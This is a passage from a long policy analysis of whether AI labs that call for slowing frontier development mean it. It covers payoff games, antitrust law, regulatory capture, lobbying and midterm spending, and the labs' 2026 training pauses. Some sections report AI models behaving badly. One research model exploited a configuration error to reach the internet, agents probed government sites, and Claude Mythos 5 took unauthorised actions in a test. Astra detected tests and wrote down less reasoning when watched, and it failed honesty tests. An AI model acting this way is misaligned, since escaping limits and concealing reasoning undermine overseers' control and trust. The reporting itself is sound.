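A purely selfish lab would ask for such a fine, because when the fine works, nobody pays it and each lab gets 3 instead of 2. But the lab would insist that the rule cover every serious rival. If the rule forced only A to slow down, A would get 0 and B would get 4. American companies fear roughly this outcome if Chinese developers remain free to race.

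The result depends on the order of the payoffs. A lab that sees little danger in racing may prefer mutual racing to mutual slowing, and then it has no reason to want the fine. If the labs face the same choice repeatedly, one that races gains 1 now but may lose 1 in every later round, once the other stops cooperating. Patient labs could therefore keep to a slowdown without a fine, provided that each can quickly see what the other is doing. But a lab may believe that a few months' lead in recursive self-improvement would decide the race for good, leaving no later rounds to worry about.

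Real labs do sometimes slow down alone. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on Astra after the July break-in. OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents, so continuing was unusually risky for it. This is compatible with the game, but it suggests that the payoffs change with events and that a bad enough accident can deter a lab partly as a fine would.

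### Why the labs cannot simply agree

The labs could try to reach the better outcome by contract, but US antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output this way, and a pact to stop developing and releasing products looks a lot like such an agreement.

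Felstead explains that the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. If the labs sign a formal pact, the risk is high. If each lab signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's products. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also evidence of an unlawful agreement.

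Antitrust law may prohibit an agreement between AI companies to limit development even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering, but the court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might see catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company that relied on this would risk years of litigation.

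Courts have reason to be suspicious, because the game above also describes a cartel. The payoff of 3 that each lab gets from mutual slowing could represent a lower risk of disaster or the money saved by spending less on research. In either case, each company gains if they all hold back but is tempted to cheat.

On September 18, 2026, four paying users of AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. They argue that the agreement would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

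Amodei wrote in September that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. Publicly agreeing with an essay is not the same as signing a contract to stop work, but the suit shows why a cautious company might say less in the future.

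Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow coordination on safety and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that legitimate collaboration on safety is already lawful. This is plausible for sharing information about attacks or testing one another's models, but much less helpful for a joint slowdown, which the game requires.

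The requests seem to vary in scope. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

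Lawmakers and agencies have options short of a full exemption. A law on joint research already protects some collaborations from per se treatment and triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending it to allow temporary limits in response to specific dangers. The agencies could also issue guidance. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be useful. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. However, guidance cannot stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

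A statute would largely solve the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. A lab that sincerely wants limits therefore has a good reason to ask for a binding rule instead of a pact. Whether a lab asks for a binding rule or only for an antitrust waiver is also a rough test of its sincerity. A waiver alone would let companies coordinate without obliging them to do anything, which might suit a would-be cartel.

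### Rules that cost rivals more

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and that it tends to serve them, for instance by keeping out new competitors. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how such rules gain support, using the example of laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists favoured these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. A coalition of this kind can pass a law that neither group could pass alone, though the bootleggers will care most about its details.

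The simplest way for a rule to favour large companies is to impose a fixed cost. If complying costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of its revenue, while a company with $100 million pays half and probably closes.

The large company also has to pay the $50 million, so the rule is not yet profitable for it. If it takes over all of its failed rival's $100 million in revenue and keeps half of that as profit, it gains $50 million and only breaks even. The strategy therefore makes more sense against many small firms, or against one that would have become large.

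Regulation can favour one firm over another of the same size, as climate policy shows. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard argues that some firms lobby for limits on carbon emissions, even though the limits raise their own costs, because their competitors would have to spend more to comply. The rules then shift market share towards the firms that can adapt cheaply. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has voluntary safety rules. A law requiring both would change little for Anthropic, but might force a less prepared competitor of the same size to hire staff and change how it works.

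### Who Anthropic's proposal would cover

Anthropic's June framework (2026) would apply the new duties only to developers whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. A developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development to be covered.

The small company in the example would therefore pay nothing, unless it also had a research budget of over $1 billion. This is a strong answer to the simplest version of the capture charge, that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups with paperwork. Some other terms would be hard on Anthropic itself. Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue, and obeying the federal rules would give it no immunity under state law.

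A developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold would still spend about a tenth of its revenue on the assumed $50 million cost. For Anthropic, whose 2026 revenue R&D World estimates at around $60 billion, the same cost would be less than 0.1%. A company approaching the threshold might hold back its growth or sell itself to a larger one. Phasing in the duties as companies grow would reduce this problem, but the framework doesn't do that.

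Companies near the revenue threshold are among the most likely challengers. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* reports that in late 2025, every dedicated model developer except OpenAI and Anthropic had annualized revenue below $1 billion. These included Mistral, the Chinese labs and xAI, which SpaceX has since bought. The market is growing fast and the figures are a year old, so some of these companies may now be above the threshold.

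Open-weight developers, which let anyone download and run their models, would find it harder to comply with Anthropic's framework. In extreme cases, the framework would let the government restrict access to a model already in use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply, but an open-weight developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Active safeguards would also count in a developer's favour in risk assessments, but users can often strip them from an open model. Small open-weight developers would be exempt, but a large one might be unable to release some models.

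That result could be reasonable if the model were dangerous, but it would also remove a cheap competitor. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the real target. It points out that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM, to analyse the July attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models hindered the work. The example shows that open models can help defenders, but not that Anthropic proposed its rules to suppress them.

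As computing gets cheaper, a computing threshold covers more developers that are nowhere near the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss this common criticism of SB 1047, a failed California bill that relied on such a threshold, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier. They would regulate companies by features such as total research spending. Anthropic's revenue and spending condition works in much the same way, so cheaper computing alone would not bring small firms under its rules.

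However, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry and others. Anthropic also expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capability might then make sense. If a start-up could build a dangerous model for a few million dollars, there would be a good safety argument for covering it. An incumbent that wanted fewer competitors would ask for the same change, and the two motives would be very hard to tell apart.

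### The charge of capture

Critics suspected Anthropic's motives before these details were widely known. When the June proposals appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would again be accused of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. In August 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

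Kahn's reply deals with the burden of regulation better than with capture. An industry can do very well under rules that keep newcomers out.

The American Conservative accepts that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions but argues that the plan would benefit the incumbent labs. It says that compliance costs would crush young companies, that a slowdown would let the incumbents spend less without fear of being overtaken, and that an agreement with China would restrain the cheap Chinese models that compete with theirs. It compares the plan to laws that American railway cartels lobbied for, which made railways publish their rates and so exposed any cartel member that secretly offered discounts. In the article's view, opening the labs' books to one another would serve the same purpose.

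The railway comparison is partly apt, since verification helps competitors keep any agreement, whether its purpose is safety or profit. The argument about spending is weaker for Anthropic than for OpenAI, whose losses were still growing. R&D World reports that Anthropic projected an adjusted operating profit of $559 million on second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion. That is a margin of only about 5%, though, so Anthropic would also benefit from lower research costs.

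The article also questions the independence of the evaluators. It reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. The article adds that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

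METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The family connection is a good reason for disclosure, but it isn't evidence that METR has softened a finding. The Accenture contract looks like the bigger problem, because an evaluator has an obvious reason to go easy on a client that pays it $200 million a year. Anthropic warns in its own framework that companies may shop around for lenient evaluators. It suggests remedies including disclosing conflicts of interest, paying evaluators from a common fund, and randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to developers. Anthropic currently chooses and pays the evaluator, but these remedies would answer much of the objection if Congress made them compulsory.

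A company that is ahead may also favor regulation because a slowdown could extend its lead. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every developer worked at half speed, a three-month lead would become a six-month lead. But a waiting period that applied only to the most advanced models would hold back the leaders and let others catch up. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days seems closer to this, so it would be an unlikely way to protect a lead.

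In his September essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has kept advocating regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. This is weak evidence of its motives, since a company that expected to profit from capture would also put up with the accusation. The terms of the June framework are better evidence. They make it unlikely that Anthropic mainly wants to crush start-ups, but it may still expect to gain an advantage over large rivals that are less ready for the rules.

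### Backing mild rules to avoid strict ones

A company may also support regulation it would rather not have. Suppose a strict law would cost it $100 million, a mild law would cost $20 million, and having no law would cost nothing. If the company sees a 10% chance of the strict law, its expected cost is $10 million, and it has no reason to support the mild one. If the chance rises to 40%, the expected cost rises to $40 million, and backing the mild law becomes worthwhile, provided that passing it would prevent the strict one. The company would then say in public that it favours regulation, even though it would still prefer no law.

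Political scientists have argued for years over how often this happens. In *The "Problem of Preferences"*, Broockman (2012) studied business groups and Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, created in 1965. Businesses often start supporting an expansion of the welfare state just before it happens. Some scholars take this as evidence that such programmes need business allies. Broockman warns that the groups may be misrepresenting what they want because they expect some law to pass. He proposes tracking how their stated views change as the political situation changes.

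In *Polluting Industries as Climate Protagonists* (2015), the political scientist Jacob Grumbach similarly argues that oil and power companies supported a 2009 bill to cap US carbon emissions largely because they expected some limit and wanted to influence it. BP and ConocoPhillips left the main business coalition for climate legislation in early 2010, after the bill's chances in the Senate had faded.

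Some of this support is sincere. Peter Swenson's *Misrepresented Interests* finds that scholars writing about Medicare have relied too much on the official positions of national business organisations and have dismissed real business support for moderate reform. Chapin (2019), reviewing this work, agrees that trade associations often opposed reform without strong backing from their members. An industry body may therefore oppose a law more strongly than the companies it represents, just as a chief executive may be friendlier to it than the company's lobbyists are.

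Even when a company sincerely supports a law, its support may not be why the law passed. Hacker and Pierson caution in *Business Power and Social Policy* against inferring influence merely because a law matches what business wanted. If Congress passes a testing requirement that Anthropic favours, the company may have persuaded legislators, or it may have endorsed what they were going to do anyway.

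The main danger of accommodation is that a weak law takes the place of a strong one. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), written by staff of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, gives an example from facial recognition. In 2019, as calls grew for a ban on police use of the technology, several companies stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it. Washington state then passed a law with Microsoft's support. According to the paper, the law provided for optional audits and consultation, far less than the ban that many campaigners wanted. It is hard to know whether the ban would have passed without Microsoft's intervention, but the law gave legislators a way to act without banning police use.

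Brennan and her colleagues feared the same outcome for AI. Amodei had just called for a federal transparency standard, and they warned that Congress might require basic disclosures while stopping states from going further. Anthropic's 2026 framework largely avoids this. In it, the company says Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passes federal rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and that even then federal law should displace state law only on specific subjects, such as testing for catastrophic risks.

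The framework is less firm about the power to block models. It offers legislators a list of options and says they could begin with a lighter approach. One option would let the agency act only through the courts. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, so it could step in only if the developer or the evaluator had found a serious danger, or if the required reports and evaluations were missing or inadequate. Anthropic presents these options as safeguards against arbitrary government action, which is a fair concern, but a company that wanted a weak law would probably propose something similar.

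Timing is another clue to companies' motives. In June 2025, when the federal government was hostile to regulation, Amodei opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was considering. If Anthropic had only wanted to head off strict rules, it could have kept quiet, since the moratorium would have blocked state rules. OpenAI's record fits accommodation better. Brennan and her colleagues write that Altman was lobbying against a minor safety provision in SB 1047 within fifteen months of his 2023 Senate testimony in favour of regulation, and that OpenAI proposed making federal requirements voluntary once the Trump administration had turned against regulation.

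By 2026 the pressure had returned. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that a "remarkable public backlash" had made policymakers unusually open to action, which he saw as an opportunity to pass good laws. A worried company would also have had reason to propose mild laws at that point, so his 2026 requests are weaker evidence of sincerity than his position in 2025.

### Telling the explanations apart

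General support for a federal AI law fits all three explanations, so it is weak evidence of a company's motives. Support for a specific bill would be stronger evidence if the bill would cost the company more than it would cost its rivals and nothing stricter was likely to pass. Neither a wish to burden rivals nor a fear of stricter rules would easily explain that support. The table lists other observations that could help distinguish the explanations.

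| What to observe | If the company wants a way out of the race | If it wants to burden rivals | If it wants to head off strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a strict bill that covers all frontier developers | Supports it | Supports it only if rivals would find it harder to obey | Opposes it or offers a milder one |
| Behaviour when the threat of regulation fades | Keeps asking for rules | Keeps asking for rules | Asks for less, or stops |
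| Preferred penalties | Larger than the gain from racing | Fixed costs that weigh most on smaller firms | Small or optional |
| Small developers whose models pose little danger | Would exempt them | Would cover them | Has no strong view |
| Stricter state laws | Accepts them, especially if they bind its rivals too | Accepts those that cost rivals more | Wants federal law to override them |
| Choice of evaluators | Wants ones that its rivals also trust | Wants ones with ties to itself | Wants to choose and pay its own |
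| An antitrust waiver with no new law | Accepts it as second best, with outside checks | Welcomes it, especially if it excludes challengers | Welcomes it as a substitute for a law |

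## Whether the companies' conduct matches their statements

Some of the behaviour that would help distinguish between these explanations is already on record. Companies in the United States must report what they spend on lobbying, and most political groups that spend heavily on elections must name their donors. Several AI developers also lost time in 2026 by holding back training or products. These records are better evidence of motive than essays, though each is incomplete.

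### What the filings leave out

A company with its own lobbyists files a quarterly report of how much it spent, which bills and subjects it raised, and which parts of government it contacted, but it doesn't have to state what it asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that listing a subject proves neither support nor opposition, so readers have to compare the list with the company's public positions. For example, Anthropic's report for July to September 2026 lists the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on export controls. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei endorses the bill in his November essay, so it is clear which side Anthropic was on. Nvidia also lobbied on export controls, but presumably to loosen them, since it sells the chips they cover.

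Even the lobbying totals are hard to compare. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million, while the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different definitions of lobbying. Nvidia used one from the tax code, and the other two used the one in the lobbying law.

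Campaign money is easier to trace, though not completely. A super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates, must disclose its donors. But it can work alongside a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret. Leading the Future, the main group opposed to strict AI rules, has such a nonprofit, called Build American AI, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Build American AI announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal rule that would override state laws. HR NEWS also finds a transparency problem on the pro-regulation side.

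### Record lobbying, on both sides of the question

Nvidia ($2.15 million), Anthropic ($2.11 million) and OpenAI ($1.53 million) each reported a company record for federal lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), though both also lobby on much besides AI. More than 500 organisations were already lobbying the federal government on AI in the first half of 2025, almost twice as many as two years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025).

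PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives first-half totals of $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI. Over nine months, then, Anthropic spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI about $3.8 million. Anthropic asks for more regulation than OpenAI and also lobbies more, which could mean that it is working for strong rules or working to shape them. In June, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), the government used export controls to stop the spread of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns. That also gave Anthropic a pressing reason to lobby, since any developer would then want a say in release rules, whatever it thought of regulation in general.

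These sums are too small to show much about whether the companies are sincere. Anthropic's $2.11 million is about 0.02% of the $10.9 billion in revenue it projected for the second quarter, and an insincere company could easily pay that much for access to legislators.

OpenAI's requests are more informative than its spending. In March 2025 it offered to collaborate with the government in exchange for regulatory relief, according to Exame, and it wanted federal requirements to be voluntary. By the third quarter of 2026 its lobbying had shifted to oversight of AI safety, cybersecurity assessments of the strongest models, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Its interest in antitrust protection is consistent with wanting to coordinate without a new law, although sharing information is a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down.

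### Two networks in the midterms

Campaign spending in 2026 was far larger, and it put people at the leading labs on opposing sides. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It backs candidates of either party who favour a single national approach to AI regulation. Its rival, Public First, supports stricter oversight. Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First in February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Later in the campaign, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's share would be around $40 million, seven times what it spent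 on lobbying in nine months.

Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races still undecided. Leading the Future's record is weaker than it looks because many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won anyway. Both networks spent mainly on primaries. An Intercept analysis cited by HR NEWS found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

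Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the June Democratic primary, 35% to 39%. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* doubts that AI money decided the result. The winner, Micah Lasher, had been the favourite from the start, backed by the retiring congressman, the governor and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech, Lasher promised to take no cues from either AI company. In South Carolina, two committees spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

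Campaign spending also failed to secure firm commitments. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Still, Leading the Future has an easier task than Public First, which has to help build a majority. In practice a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a few grateful senators can be enough to block or weaken it.

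Anthropic's gift is fairly good evidence that it supports strict AI rules. Two of the winners whom Public First helped, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, wrote some of the most sweeping state AI laws in the country. A company that wanted only to head off strict rules would be unlikely to pay to help send these two men to Congress. Anthropic might still have given the money because it expected such rules to hurt its rivals more.

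The Brockmans' donations suggest the opposite. The money was their own, not OpenAI's, but Greg Brockman is the company's president and co-wrote its November essay on limits. Between the donation and the essay, the group he had funded helped defeat Bores, who wrote New York's disclosure law. Brockman could want federal limits and dislike state ones without contradicting himself, but OpenAI's employees were apparently not persuaded. They protested over the Bores race, and he then dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

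### OpenAI stops twice

A developer gives up more when it holds back its own work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) links the pause to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

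The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its test environments. They found several, some through previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after repairs and with internet access cut off. It later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it expects to stop again as new problems emerge, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty,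 according to Stanciuc's (2026) *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

OpenAI gave something up each time it paused, but the pauses followed accidents and failed tests. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same to avoid another break-in, more lawsuits and the loss of more staff. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without the August pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will stop when it sees a danger, but weaker evidence that it would accept a limit before anything went wrong.

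OpenAI's release of the first Astra model is evidence that its conduct doesn't match its statements. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and released the model that month. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers had found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe.

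### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's record from the summer is muddled. In mid-August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. On September 1 it disclosed that it had paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of those models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Incidents disclosed in July had prompted the pause. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. The August statement may have been accurate, since most training continued, but it left the impression that only OpenAI had needed to stop anything.

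The delay Amodei announced on November 30 is a stronger signal because no incident forced it. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, from November to January. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and adopted the 14-day wait before a new model may help with capabilities research. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to alignment and security, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Self-interest could explain some of this, since a stolen model is also a commercial loss, but it is harder to explain reassigning 100 capabilities staff in the middle of a race that way.

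Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a contest where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project disagrees about its effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the project's forecasting model and estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive only slightly later. The delay is small because only pretraining stops, while researchers keep finding better methods that the later run can use.

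| Measure | Median delay in the forecasting model |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI takes over its own research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |

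The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. They also leave out the delay's main purpose, which was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of that work could be valuable even if the dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. But if Lifland is roughly right, the delay took away little of Anthropic's research lead, so it is a weaker signal than "six weeks" suggests. The commercial loss could be larger, because customers may have to wait longer for the next product. The less noticed 14-day wait, which is still an experiment, would do more, provided that Anthropic keeps to it when a rival is close behind.

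Amodei also reports that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. Outsiders with an employee's access can embarrass a developer, so the promise carries some risk for the company. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the comparison with bank supervisors, who matter only because the government can penalize banks. Anthropic's evaluators have no such backing. They can tell the public about a broken promise, if their contracts allow it, but any consequences depend on whether customers, staff or legislators react.

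### Rules that a company can rewrite

In 2025, Rodriguez explains, OpenAI changed its safety policy to reserve the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. The provision is candid about competitive pressure, and it supports OpenAI's argument that one company can't hold a standard alone. But it also means that the least careful developer could cause others to loosen their safeguards. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole policy, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical. The new version could well be stricter, but nobody outside the company can require it to be.

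Karpf raises a different doubt, observing that Amodei was worried enough to write the September essay but not to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic went ahead on November 19 and sold about $81 billion of shares, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The essay announcing the delay appeared 11 days later. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a mission against profit, so shareholders cannot simply demand faster development. But they can sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it harder to pay staff in stock and raise more money.

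A defender could say that a company needs capital to stay at the frontier, where Amodei's race to the top works best. Anthropic has argued along these lines, saying that a pause by one lab would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing, according to Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's September essay. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify almost any amount of growth. OpenAI is expanding as well. It put off its own listing until 2027, but in November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

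### Where the industry divides

Industry support for restraint comes mostly from a few frontier labs and their staff, while investors have mainly funded opponents of restraint. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mostly to Republicans. Their firm has invested heavily in AI start-ups, which could suffer from rules that large labs helped to write. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the Y Combinator-backed video company Argil, complained that Amodei's plan would let incumbents shut out new competitors (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Investors are not unanimous, however. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, distanced himself from it in October.

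Employees seem to favor restraint, judging by those who speak up. More than 1,300 eventually signed the July letter, according to Fist and Khan. They can also put pressure on companies in ways outside critics can't, by leaving or by refusing to join. The protest over Brockman's second donation is the clearest case in 2026 of staff changing how a frontier lab leader used money.

Nvidia profits from every developer's expansion and has shown no sign of supporting a slowdown. After the July break-in, Nvidia started an alliance of more than 100 organisations, including Microsoft, SpaceX and the Linux Foundation, to write security standards for AI agents, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. Such standards might have prevented the break-in, but they would not slow development. Open-weight developers have another reason to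 resist binding rules, because one of the main subjects of lobbying in 2026 was whether developers may publish their models' parameters at all.

Meta's conduct is hard to reconcile with its conditional 2025 promise to halt development. Its chief AI scientist signed the July letter, but the company has announced $65 million for two groups that support AI-friendly candidates in state elections. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted Meta's speed with OpenAI's caution. There is little evidence for judging Microsoft. Suleyman's support for pacing has not yet required the company to give anything up, and its lobbying totals do not separate AI from its other products.

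Hassabis has expressed Google's support for pacing AI development, but the company has not slowed its own. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. This is consistent with Hassabis's position, since he made his support for a pause conditional on others pausing too, but it means Google is not committed to slowing down until someone else arranges a wider pause.

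OpenAI's conduct matches the modest version of its statements. It has stopped when its models got out of control, as Altman said it would, and it published sensitive data on its progress. It also released Astra without a clear answer from its testers and kept the option of loosening its safeguards, and its president funded opponents of strict rules. None of this suggests that OpenAI would volunteer for a binding limit that its competitors could escape.

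Anthropic comes closest to acting on what it says. It has spent money to help elect people who write strict laws, and it delayed a model when nothing had gone wrong. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, which seems fair. Its sacrifices have been small compared with its growth, and it has chosen how large each one would be.

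## Surveys and experiments on support for limits

Companies choose how much to sacrifice voluntarily, so requiring more of them would take a law, which legislators are more likely to pass if many people want it. Surveys can measure public support for limits, but not whether the companies' appeals persuaded anyone, because supporters may have favoured limits all along. Testing that requires an experiment in which researchers randomly choose some people to read an endorsement, then compare their answers with those of people who didn't read it.

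### AI researchers

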